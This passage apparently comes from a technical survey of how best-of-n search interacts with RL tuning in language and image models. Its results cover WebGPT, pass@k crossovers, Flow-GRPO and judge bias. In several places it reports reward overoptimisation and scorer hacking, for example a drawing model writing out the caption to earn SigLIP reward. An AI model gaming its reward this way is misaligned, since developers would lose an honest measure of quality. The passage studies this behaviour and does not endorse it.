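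At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred the base model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from the tuned model to single answers from the base model 58% of the time. When both models used best-of-n, the tuned model no longer had a clear advantage, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main system, which used best-of-64 from the base model. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

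These comparisons show that training added little to search. The published preferences also allow a rough estimate of how much search adds to training, which a developer who has already trained a model needs to know. People preferred best-of-64 from the base model to a single base answer 68% of the time, and a single tuned answer to a single base answer 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these preferences correspond to score differences of 0.75 and 0.32. If best-of-64 from the tuned model is only as good as best-of-64 from the base model, it scores 0.43 above a single tuned answer, so people would prefer it about 61% of the time. On this estimate, search helped the tuned model a little over half as much as it helped the base model.

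This is close to what theory predicts even if nothing goes wrong. With normally distributed scores, best-of-4 gains 44% as much as best-of-64, and reinforcement learning here gained 43% as much. If the tuned model was equivalent to the base model's best-of-4, its best-of-64 would match the base model's best-of-256, and people would prefer it to the base model's best-of-64 only about 54% of the time. Telling 54% from 50% with any confidence takes roughly 600 comparisons, so a benefit of this size could easily go unnoticed.

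The results count against the idea that training raised every score by the same amount, as exponential tilting does with normal scores. In that case, the tuned model would have kept its 58% advantage when both models used best-of-64.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than search did, as it later did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Nakano and colleagues stopped training at a KL divergence of about 12 over a whole session of browsing and answering, compared with at most 3.17 for best-of-64.

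### Why the gains overlapped

Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the combination did so little. Training and search optimised the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, especially with reinforcement learning. Training also made the policy's outputs less varied (it lowered their entropy), so 64 draws covered fewer possibilities.

Human preferences alone can't separate these explanations, because under both, selected answers from the tuned model would be no better than selected answers from the base model. The reward model's scores would help. If the tuned model's selected answers scored much higher but people liked them no better, the cause would be the reward model. If they scored hardly any higher, the cause would be a lack of variety or the ordinary overlap calculated above.

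Some indirect evidence suggests overoptimisation. The researchers trained a second reward model on separate data and found that it predicted human preferences well, but they claimed this only for policies not trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have exploited weaknesses that both reward models shared. The comparisons used to train the main reward model also came mostly from imitation-trained policies and best-of-n, so its training data contained fewer answers like the tuned model's.

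Some of the advantage of best-of-64 over training comes from making more attempts, regardless of the reward model. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one. Because the web is unpredictable, it also helps that the system can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Training can improve the choice of searches, but a single attempt still depends on the pages it happens to find.

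The quality of the base model matters too. Nakano and colleagues tuned the length of imitation training and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the base model and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, the comparison would have made reinforcement learning look more valuable than it was. They also proposed changing the training objective to improve best-of-n performance, which later work on max@k training pursued.

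### Reranking in GopherCite and training at larger scales

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind describe a similar system, GopherCite, which answers questions with quotations from web pages. They built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. For each question, GopherCite retrieves several documents through Google Search and cycles through them, showing the model one document for each answer it samples. It then picks one answer by best-of-n, which the researchers call reranking.

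Menick and colleagues report that their GopherCite results agree with WebGPT's on how reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning when reranking selects the answer. This makes it less likely that WebGPT's result was a quirk of its browser or its training run. But GopherCite, like WebGPT, used one reward model for both training and reranking, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

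Lost variety should matter less in GopherCite than in an ordinary chatbot, because even a policy that always gives the same answer to the same input would produce different answers from different documents. When a chat model answers an identical prompt sixteen times, the answers vary only through random sampling, so the developer in the running example could gain less from search than either of these systems did.

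Hou, Du and colleagues (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024) trained policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size. The larger policies improved less, as Gao and colleagues had found with best-of-n at much smaller scales. A stronger policy has less to gain, and its answers may also be harder for a fixed reward model to judge.

On four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, training with the reward model improved performance much less than using it for best-of-n on the untrained policy. For example, with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt during training, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose only from 48.2% to 51.4%. Search may therefore still have a lot to add after training. However, Hou and colleagues also found that rewards kept rising late in training while benchmark performance barely improved. If the policy was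 already exploiting the reward model by then, best-of-n with the same reward model would add less than its results on the untrained policy suggest. The experiment doesn't settle which is true, because they scored only one answer per question from each trained policy.

### Search with an exact answer checker

An exact answer checker always selects a correct answer if one is among the k samples, so best-of-k accuracy equals pass@k. If search with such a checker adds less to a model after tuning, the cause must be the policy, which either has less room to improve or gives less varied answers.

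In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning with an exact checker. They tested it before and after training on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and on the easier MATH-500 benchmark. The last two columns follow from their results.

| Problems | Model | 1 draw | 16 draws | Gain | Share of failures removed |
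|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Base | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 points | 22% |
| AIME | Tuned | 19.3% | 40.0% | 20.7 points | 26% |
| MATH-500 | Base | 71.1% | 82.9% | 11.8 points | 41% |
| MATH-500 | Tuned | 84.4% | 94.7% | 10.3 points | 66% |

Search added about as much to the tuned model as to the base model on AIME, where both had plenty of room to improve. On MATH-500, the tuned model gained slightly less, but search removed a much larger share of its remaining failures than of the base model's. The tuned model had lost variety. On AIME, sixteen answers from the base model had 15.6 distinct openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the tuned model. At sixteen draws, this loss had little visible effect on whether the tuned model found a correct answer.

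A tuned model's advantage over its base model can disappear with hundreds of draws. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after training with exact checkers. The tuned models scored higher at one draw, but the base models had overtaken them by 256 draws. They concluded that training had mainly made the models better at producing solutions the base models could already find.

### When the crossovers are real

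Two measured pass@k curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026) points out in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that researchers estimate pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ from the same answers, so an unlucky set of problems can shift a long stretch of the curve in the same direction. Separate error bars at each $k$ therefore can't establish that the curves really cross.

Yang instead studies the difference

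$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k_{\text{tuned}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

measured on the same problems for both models. By repeatedly reweighting the problems at random, with one weight per problem for all values of $k$, Yang builds a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. The data support a crossover only if the entire band is above zero at some number of draws and below zero at some larger number.

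Few published crossovers meet this criterion. Yang examined nine public tuned models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for those four all appeared to cross, at 25 to 74 draws. Just one of the nine met the criterion, and only narrowly. It no longer did after correction for multiple testing.

The limit on answer length can also hide or create a crossover. The checker marks an answer wrong if the limit cuts it off, which usually hurts the base model more because its answers tend to be longer. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, there was no crossover at a limit of about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the tuned model's. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but the data didn't support the crossover. The data did support one at 32,000 tokens, where only 5.6%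 of the base model's answers were cut off.

Yang then tested four tuned models at this longer limit, sampling 128 answers to each of 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data.

| Tuned model | Lead over base at 1 draw | Lead at 128 draws | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
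| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The change in each tuned model's lead over its base model equals the tuned model's gain from search minus the base model's gain. Going from 1 to 128 draws added 9.6 points less to DeepScaleR than to its base model, and 13.5 points less to ProRL than to its own. The differences were 4.5 points for AceReason and 3.8 for Skywork. Search added less to all four tuned models than to their base models, but the data support a real difference only for DeepScaleR and ProRL.

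### A few problems become unreachable

Yang found that ProRL training had opposite effects on two AIME problems that the base model had solved equally often, with 14 correct answers out of 128 on each. The trained model solved one of them 105 times out of 128 and never solved the other. Training could also cause a crossover by making every difficult problem slightly harder for the model, but that isn't the pattern Yang found.

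Such splits matter much more with many draws than with one. If a single answer is correct with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ draws is $1 - (1-q)^k$. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one in 256 draws. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 10% but lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average single-draw accuracy rises from 1% to 5%. With 256 draws, however, the tuned model almost always solves the first problem but has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second, so its average is 51%, compared with 92% for the base model.

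In the test with 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. They solved only about a dozen that the base model had never solved. Removing those 33 problems eliminated the crossover, but removing the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved did not.

More than 99% of the answers to the lost problems reached a proper conclusion, so the failures were not due to answers running out of space. More than half of the answers gave the same wrong result. Yang also took nine problems on which ProRL kept failing and gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model. Even then, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

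For these problems, a better way of choosing among samples can't help until the policy produces a correct answer. A learned reward model might do even worse, since nearly all the samples would repeat the same wrong answer. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, would usually return that wrong answer too.

#### How large the loss is

Yang also trained several models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them with up to 4,096 draws on 3,000 new problems. The four trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method, all fell behind the base model at around 200 draws and were still behind at 4,096, although only one of these crossovers met the strict criterion.

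The loss was small compared with the gain from training. At a single draw, one of the GRPO models led the base model by 23 percentage points. At 4,096 draws, the four models trailed the base model by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, or about half a percentage point. For a developer limited to sixteen draws, these crossovers are little reason to prefer the base model.

A version that Yang trained on worked solutions instead of rewards never fell behind the base model, and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096 draws. It also kept more variety than the GRPO models. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, it gave an average of 8.6 distinct final answers, compared with about 4 for the GRPO models and 18.2 for the base model. However, the two kinds of training used different sets of problems, so the training method may not be the only cause of these differences.

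Zhang and colleagues show that most of the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't require losing so much variety. They ran the base and tuned models together and used the tuned model's token whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Otherwise they sampled from the base model. The tuned model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet single-draw accuracy on AIME was 18.4%, close to the 19.3% of the tuned model alone.

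With 256 draws, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the tuned model alone. A random mixture of complete answers from the two models, with the same single-draw accuracy as the combination, solved about 61.5%. The advantage therefore came from combining the models within each answer. The method runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation than either model alone for the same number of draws.

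The reinforcement learning in all these experiments used exact checkers. Training against a learned reward model can reduce variety in other ways, such as by making every answer longer or more polished. The crossovers show that lost variety can limit search even when the picker makes no errors. They don't show how much variety a chat model loses when its developer trains it on human preferences.

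### When tuning raises the whole curve

Tuning seems to have a much more lasting advantage when a language model draws pictures by writing code. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write SVG, a text format that describes drawings as shapes, lines and colours. A program turns the code into an image, and SigLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions, scores how well the image fits the request from 0 to 1. This score is the reward, and code that doesn't produce an image gets 0.

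SigLIP is a learned scorer, but it measures similarity between images and text, not which image people would prefer. Chen and colleagues used it to compute best-of-n curves for six versions of the model, saved between steps 30 and 900 of training. Later versions scored higher than the step-30 version at every number of draws, but their lead shrank as the number of draws grew, so by this measure also, search added less to a model that had received more training.

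Chen and colleagues estimated when the step-30 version would catch up by fitting straight lines to the shrinking leads and extending them to zero. The lines reached zero at between $10^6$ and $10^8$ draws, whereas Yue and colleagues had reported crossovers in mathematics at $10^2$ to $10^3$. Chen and colleagues concluded that no practical amount of search on the early model could match the improvements from training.

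#### How far to trust the extrapolation

Extrapolating the later model's lead as a straight line against the logarithm of the number of draws can badly underestimate how many draws the early model needs to catch up, even when both models' scores are normally distributed. Suppose the early model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the later model's have a mean 2.25 higher and a standard deviation of 0.5. The later model's expected best score is then higher by about 1.74 with 4 draws and 1.08 with 64. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at about 6,000 draws, but the early model catches up only after more than 150,000, because the expected maximum of normal scores grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of draws.

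The lead may also disappear sooner than the line predicts. If training has left the later model with only a few good drawings for a prompt, its curve will flatten once a batch usually contains the best of them, while the early model's curve may keep rising. If both models can reach the same maximum score, the lead may shrink towards zero without the curves ever crossing.

Yang tested a similar extrapolation. Using 256 answers per problem, Yang predicted the difference between each trained model and its base at 4,096 draws, then drew the extra answers for the hard problems. The predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five models. Their uncertainty intervals contained the measured values but were about ten times as wide as the effects. With 256 answers, a success rate of one in 1,000 is hard to distinguish from one in 100,000, yet 4,096 draws will almost always include a correct answer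 in the first case and rarely in the second.

That prediction went only sixteen times beyond the data, while extending a curve from 1,000 draws to a million would go 1,000 times beyond. Similarity scores contain more information than right-or-wrong marks, so extrapolating them may work somewhat better, but only if the rarest drawings follow the same trend as the common ones. The range from $10^6$ to $10^8$ reflects differences between the lines fitted to different versions and doesn't include the uncertainty from extrapolating.

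The comparison begins at step 30 of training, so it doesn't show the best-of-n curve of the original, untuned model. On a separate test of whether drawings contained the right objects, attributes and arrangements, the original model scored 8.8 out of 100, the step-30 version 7.4 and the step-900 version 61.7. The step-30 version was no better than the original on a single sample, but the two could still differ in how varied their samples are, which matters more as the number of samples grows.

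These scores also help explain why the results differ from those in mathematics. The language model could barely draw before training, so it had much more to learn than how to choose among good drawings it already made. The crossovers in mathematics involved models that could already solve many of the problems. The metrics also differ, since pass@k stops rising once a model has solved a problem, while a similarity score can keep improving.

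Chen and colleagues used SigLIP for training, selection and evaluation, so the curves can't show whether the selected drawings are better by any other standard. A separate AI judge gave the step-900 version a score of 61.7, which makes it unlikely that training only exploited SigLIP, but that score is for single drawings, not the best of many. Searching for a high SigLIP score could still select drawings that exploit its quirks. The researchers had to ban written text from the drawings because a model could earn a high reward by writing out the caption. They also found that training with SigLIP tended to produce muted colours, while training with CLIP, a similar network, tended to produce plain reds and blues. With a million samples, the highest-scoring image might have colours that SigLIP scores highly without being a better drawing.

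## Best-of-n and random search added to tuned image models

Image models allow a closer comparison of a base model with its tuned version because both can start from the same random noise. A number called the seed determines this noise, so random search means trying several seeds for one prompt and keeping the image with the highest score.

The starting noise and the first few steps determine much of a picture's layout. Bhatnagar split the 40 steps of generating each picture between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its tuned version, using 33 prompts on which tuning had helped a lot. Using the tuned model for the first 8 steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the benefit of tuning, compared with only 30% when the base model ran the first 8 and the tuned model ran the rest. If no seed leads to the requested layout early on, choosing among the finished pictures probably won't yield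 a correct one.

### How search overfits to its scorer

Ma and colleagues found that trying more starting noises could keep improving the results but could also lead to the verifier hacking described earlier.

A scorer's incidental preferences can cause such an effect. Suppose a user asks for a street with a red car in it, and the scorer assigns higher confidence to large objects in the middle of the frame. All sixteen pictures may contain a red car, but the one with the largest, most central car would score highest. With 1,000 seeds, the winner might be a close-up with hardly any street. If the same scorer evaluates the result, the close-up counts as an improvement. A model tuned against that scorer may already favour close-ups before any search.

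### When the evaluating score also picks the image

Wang and Ying compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the base model on prompts harder than those used in training. They generated 128 images per prompt from each model and selected the best using the same score they used for evaluation, so the results show the most that any selection method could achieve on that score. The outcome was different for each of the three kinds of task.

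The base model overtook the tuned ones on composition prompts, which ask for particular objects, numbers and arrangements. The training prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark that checks images with an object detector. The test prompts came from GenEval2, a harder benchmark with 800 prompts. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, estimates the probability that each requested element is right. The image's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one failed element can lower the score a lot. An image that gets 1 for three elements and 0.01 for the fourth scores only 0.32.

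The table compares the base model with the official release of a model tuned by Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image models.

| Images per prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Lead of tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.036 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.009 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | −0.002 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | −0.019 |

The final deficit is small, and at 128 images the estimate depends on a single batch per prompt. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same reversal occurred with three other training methods, at between 8 and 64 images. It also occurred on another set of composition prompts and with BAGEL, an image model with a different architecture. BAGEL's tuned version scored 0.689 at 64 images, against 0.717 for the base model.

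Search still helped the tuned model despite the reversal. Drawing sixteen images per prompt more than doubled its score, and the gain was about 86% as large as the base model's. A developer who has already tuned such a model would therefore still benefit a great deal from search on these prompts. The reversal matters more to a developer who plans to draw at least 32 images per prompt and is deciding whether to tune the model.

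#### What training had changed

The quantile lift became negative among the highest-scoring images, as it must for untuned models to overtake tuned ones with more draws. The losses were clearest on the most complicated prompts, those with nine or ten elements, where tuning hardly changed the average score of a single image but all four tuned models did worse at 128 draws than without tuning. On prompts with three or four elements, tuning improved single images substantially, but the advantage mostly disappeared with more draws.

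Stopping the training earlier didn't help. A Flow-GRPO checkpoint that scored 0.88 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for the official model, fell behind the base model with only four images.

Wang and Ying also measured how much the images for each prompt differed, using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance between two images. The average distance was 0.698 for the base model and 0.576 for the tuned one. Lost variety may have contributed to the reversal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained with their own method, QUPO, also produced less varied images than the base model yet stayed ahead of it at 128 images. Search depends on drawing a few very good images, and a varied set may contain none.

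#### Text that approaches a perfect score

For text rendering, the score compares the letters that a text-recognition program finds with the letters requested. If one of nine requested letters is wrong, the score is $1 - 1/9$, or about 0.89. The tuned models scored higher at every number of draws, but their lead shrank a lot as their scores approached 1.

Of the three tests, this one is closest to the case of a developer who searches with the reward used in training. Training, selection and evaluation all used the same kind of text score, and only the prompts were new. The requested texts averaged 36 characters, about twice the average length in training. Theory predicts a shrinking lead when two models approach the same maximum, so the shrinkage doesn't indicate that training damaged the tuned models' best images.

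#### A lasting lead on preference scores

The third test used models that predict which images people prefer. Wang and Ying trained with PickScore, then selected and evaluated images with HPSv2 on different prompts. The tuned models' lead over the base model stayed about the same from 1 to 128 images, so search improved both by roughly the same amount.

The result is consistent with a nearly constant lift across the score distribution, including its top. It shows that tuning doesn't always use up the gains from search. But HPSv2 was the only evaluation metric, and the two preference models may share errors. If both score saturated colours too highly, for example, the tuned model could keep its lead without producing images that people like better.

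### A ceiling belongs to a set of prompts

The official Flow-GRPO model scores 0.95 on GenEval and 0.235 for a single image on GenEval2. The scales differ, because GenEval applies pass-or-fail rules and GenEval2 averages probabilities, but the base model also drops from 0.63 to 0.18. On GenEval2, searching over sixteen images adds 0.27 to the tuned model's score. A developer who looked only at GenEval might decide that search was hardly worth trying, because the model is within 0.05 of the maximum score there.

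Bhatnagar's study covers prompts between these extremes. Its 398 test prompts use GenEval's sentence patterns but didn't appear in training. Of these, 258 combine familiar objects in harder ways, such as three objects that each need a specified colour. The other 140 are simpler requests for everyday objects that the training reward could not recognise. With a single image per prompt, the tuned model is correct for 92.8% of the simpler requests, which is near the ceiling, and for 54.6% of the harder combinations, which is far below it.

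### When the picker and the judge differ

Bhatnagar mainly asked whether an image chosen by a practical picker from sixteen base-model images could match a single image from the tuned model. The picker was InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Each image's score was the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the requested scene.

A selected image counted as correct only if two separate automatic judges both passed it. One was another vision-language model, which answered questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other was an object detector combined with a colour classifier. Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the sixteen draws and the main statistical test in a written plan before generating any test image, which prevented choosing whichever comparison came out best.

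In this registered test, best-of-16 from the base model scored 9.3 points below a single image from the tuned model, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 12.8 points. Doubling the draws to 32 raised best-of-n accuracy only from 58.8% to 60.3%. The gap was 8.1 points in a similar test on FLUX.1-dev, another image model.

The picker showed few signs of overfitting within this range. Across all prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 images. On the prompts with new objects, it peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32, a drop too small to matter in practice.

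#### The smaller gap that people see

The two automatic judges gave opposite results. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points ahead when scored by the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to examine one selected base image and one random tuned image for every prompt. None of the labellers was an author of the study, and they could not see which model had made each image. They marked each requested element as right or wrong, and an image passed only if every element was right.

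All the judges in the table assessed the same 796 images. Bhatnagar computed the differences before rounding.

| Judge | Base model, best-of-16 | Tuned model, one image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |
| Both automatic judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 points |

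Bhatnagar decided on this human check after seeing the registered result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. A second check, whose plan was fixed before its images were drawn, found a gap of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.1), so the direction of the gap is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

#### Where the tuned model is far ahead

Almost all of the gap comes from 79 prompts that ask for one object in a particular position relative to another. On these prompts, people judged best-of-16 from the base model to be 37 points behind a single image from the tuned model in the first check and 39 points behind in the second. On the other 319 prompts, best-of-16 was about 2 points ahead in both checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

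Picking better among the base model's images can't close the gap on position prompts, because the base model rarely draws the right layout. In another check, people looked through up to eight base images per prompt and found a correct one for only 51.9% of position prompts, whereas a single tuned image was correct for 92.4%. On prompts without a position, three base images included a correct one about as often as a single tuned image was correct. This procedure may favour the base model, since a lenient labeller has up to eight chances to pass a wrong base image and only one to pass a wrong tuned image. Any such bias would make the gap on position prompts look smaller, so it can't explain the gap.

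Tuning could also leave a weakness that search on the base model avoids. Some test prompts asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles, whereas the training prompts had given a number for only one kind. On these prompts, people judged best-of-16 from the base model to be 18 points ahead of a single image from the tuned model. The combined result for all 398 prompts therefore depends on the mix of prompt types in the test.

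### What the same picker adds to the tuned model

These comparisons set many images from the base model against one from the tuned model. A developer with a tuned model needs to know what happens when it gets sixteen tries too, which Bhatnagar measured with the same picker and the two automatic judges. The last two columns follow from the reported accuracies.

| Prompts | Model | One image | Best-of-16 | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
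|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | Base | 41.2% | 58.8% | 18 | 30% |
| All 398 | Tuned | 68.0% | 77.8% | 10 | 31% |
| 258 harder combinations | Base | 27.2% | 46.0% | 19 | 26% |
| 258 harder combinations | Tuned | 54.6% | 68.6% | 14 | 31% |
| 140 with new objects | Base | 67.1% | 82.3% | 15 | 46% |
| 140 with new objects | Tuned | 92.8% | 94.9% | 2 | 29% |

Over all prompts, search added a little more than half as many points to the tuned model's score as to the base model's, but it removed about 30% of the failures in both cases. The gain was smaller mostly because the tuned model had fewer failures left to fix.

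The shares are nearly equal partly because opposite differences happen to offset each other in the average. Search removed a larger share of the tuned model's failures than of the base model's on the harder combinations, but a smaller share on the new objects. The tuned model was close to the ceiling on the new objects, and sixteen times as many images raised its accuracy by only about 2 points.

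The tuned model produced many more correct images than the picker found. A perfect picker would find a correct image more often among four tuned images than among 32 base images, where it would succeed on about 81% of the prompts. It would also do better with four tuned images than InternVL3.5-8B did with sixteen. Tuning reduced the variety in a set of 32 images from the equivalent of 4.3 clearly different images to 3.1, but on these prompts the weak picker was the more immediate limit.

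It probably also helped that the picker differed from the reward used in training. Training against a reward removes many of the mistakes that the reward can detect, so a picker that detects other mistakes has more left to correct. On the harder combinations, the training reward was a slightly worse picker for the base model than InternVL3.5-8B (43.2% accuracy against 46.0%). Bhatnagar doesn't report how well the training reward selects among tuned images. A developer who reuses it as the picker shouldn't expect the same 10-point gain.

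### Why judges mislead on selected images

People and the automatic judges disagreed because selection changes which mistakes reach the judge. Suppose one in sixteen wrong images has a flaw that vision-language models tend to miss. A judge that misses this flaw passes about 6% of wrong images taken at random. Now suppose the base model produces sixteen wrong images for a prompt. There is a 64% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a picker that also misses it will choose an image with it. The same judge then passes 64% of the selected wrong images.

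Bhatnagar found a milder form of this pattern. Among the images that people rejected in the first human check, the vision-language judge passed 34.7% of the selected base images but only 18.8% of the unselected tuned images. In the second check, the rates were 40.9% and 6.7%. For example, the judge passed a selected image of a mouse lying in a bowl, but people rejected it.

Changing to another vision-language judge didn't solve the problem. A model from a different family and a model four times as large each passed about a third of the selected images that were wrong. Bhatnagar also raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.82, but this barely helped. The original judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong selected images in the second check.

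The detector judge was biased towards the tuned model. It passed 89.7% of the correct tuned images but 78.9% of the correct selected base images. Most of this difference came from prompts with colours, for which the judge used the same colour classifier as the training reward. Training may have led the model to produce colours that the classifier recognises easily, which would make an equally correct base image more likely to fail.

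Bhatnagar tested that explanation by substituting a colour classifier trained elsewhere. On the colour prompts, the pass rates for correct tuned and correct base images still differed by 21 points in the first check and 13 in the second. Sharing the classifier therefore explains at most part of the bias. Checking colours object by object may suit the tuned model's images even without any shared component.

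When search is added to a tuned model, a judge that resembles the picker inflates the measured benefit of search, and one that resembles the training reward inflates the measured benefit of tuning. Requiring two different judges to agree reduced the false passes but did not remove the detector's bias in favour of tuned images.

#### How much of the gain people confirm

People also judged 58.0% of single base images correct. In the other two checks, they judged the picker's choice correct for 70.4% and 71.1% of prompts. Search on the base model therefore gained about 12 or 13 points by human judgement, compared with about 17.5 by the automatic rule. These figures come from separate random draws of images, but the human-judged gains again correspond to removing about 30% of the failures.

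People did not check the images selected from the tuned model, so the rise from 68.0% to 77.8% depends on automatic judges. They did judge single tuned images and found 76% to 79% correct, which leaves 21% to 24% for search to fix. If search removed 30% of these failures, as it did for base images, the gain would be 6 or 7 points instead of 10. Confirming this estimate would require human labels on selected tuned images.

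### Why the two studies differ

The base model overtook the tuned models in Wang and Ying's composition tests, but not in Bhatnagar's. With a perfect picker, the tuned model's lead in Bhatnagar's tests shrank from 26.8 points at one image to 11.8 at 32. On 156 difficult prompts, the tuned model still led by 14 points after Bhatnagar drew 128 images per prompt from each model.

A separate picker can't explain this difference, because Bhatnagar's figures here also come from letting the judges pick. Wang and Ying repeated their test with one vision-language model selecting and another judging, and the reversal remained. The number of images doesn't explain it either, since both studies went up to 128 on difficult prompts.

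The choice of prompts is the most likely explanation. Bhatnagar's prompts keep the sentence patterns of the training benchmark, and about a fifth of them specify a position, the type of request tuning helped most. GenEval2's prompts are longer and more complicated, and some include two different counts, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". In Bhatnagar's own results, search on the base model did better on prompts of that kind.

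The difference in judges may also contribute. Bhatnagar's rule included the detector, which misses more correct base images than correct tuned ones, while Wang and Ying relied on vision-language models. In Bhatnagar's test, a perfect picker needed 4.0 base images to match one tuned image under the vision-language judge alone, compared with 7.5 when both judges had to agree. A judge more favorable to the base model makes a reversal easier to find.

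Neither study applied its scoring to the other's prompts, so the effects of the prompts and the judges can't be separated. Both studies found that more draws reduce the tuned model's lead on composition and text. In Bhatnagar's test of text rendering, a single tuned image was correct 57.5% of the time, against 32.8% for a base image. The base model matched the tuned model's rate after about six images when the training reward was used to choose among them. An automatic judge scored the images, without a human check.

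### Guided search against random search

Random search doesn't use what it learns from one image to choose the next, so a more directed method might get more from the same number of images. Bhatnagar tested a method similar to one proposed by Ma and colleagues, which looks near the best starting noise found so far. It generates four images from independent noises and finds the one the picker likes best. If that image began from noise $z$, each new noise is

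$$z' = \sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}\, z + \lambda\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\lambda$ sets how far to move. The square root keeps the new noise at the same overall strength, so the model still receives the kind of input it expects. With $\lambda = 1$ the method reduces to random search, and with a small $\lambda$ it makes only slight variations on the best image. Bhatnagar used $\lambda = 0.5$ and three further rounds of four images, for a total of sixteen.

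The guided search was correct for 60.6% of the prompts, compared with 58.8% for plain best-of-16. The gain of 1.8 points had a 95% interval from −1.7 to +5.3, so the experiment doesn't establish that guidance helped. When scored by the vision-language judge alone, guided search did slightly worse than random search.

The search found images that the picker preferred. The opening round supplied the winner for 76 of the 398 prompts and the last round for 116, whereas each round would have supplied about 100 if later rounds had been no better than the first. But higher picker scores produced few additional correct images. On position prompts, the method reached 48.1%, compared with 40.3% for random search and 78.0% for a single image from a tuned model, so it recovered only a small part of the gain from tuning.

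#### Counting the cost of scoring

Other methods score unfinished images and abandon the poor ones. Breadth-first search, for example, generates several candidates together, scores them partway through, and continues from the most promising. Researchers usually compare these methods by the number of passes through the image model, which leaves out the time spent on scoring.

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out scoring time can change which method looks best. With the image model Wan2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search was slightly ahead of best-of-n when both could use the same large number of passes, but best-of-n was ahead when both had the same running time. Breadth-first search scored candidates frequently, while best-of-n used that time to make more of them.

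The method Rawal and colleagues propose saves time by making rough drafts. It runs fewer steps, skips some layers of the network, and estimates some intermediate values from earlier steps. It then picks the best draft and finishes only that one with the full model. They report that this beat best-of-n and the guided searches at equal running time on three image models. They tested search on pretrained models, so their results don't show how much drafts would help after tuning, when the candidates are more alike.

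#### Many candidates at the top mark

The picker also had a score ceiling. When a vision-language model gave each draft a whole-number mark from 1 to 10, two or more drafts tied for the highest mark on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 tied on roughly 30%. The picker's choice among tied drafts was effectively random, so generating more drafts would mostly have increased the number that tied.

Rawal and colleagues break these ties by comparing drafts directly. They first score each draft separately and keep the better half. Next they compare drafts that are close in the ranking, update the ranking, and again keep the better half. Finally they compare every remaining pair. For 64 drafts, this takes 64 scorings and 168 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair from the start would take 2,016 comparisons.

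Bhatnagar's picker used a probability instead of a whole-number mark, which makes exact ties less likely but doesn't guarantee a better ranking. With the 8-billion-parameter picker, best-of-16 from the base model had an accuracy of 58.8%. Pickers with 14 and 38 billion parameters raised this only to 61.8% and 59.6%. When people judged one random set of images, they saw a bigger improvement of 4.3 points from the largest picker, but part of that may have been chance.

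### What an extra correct image costs

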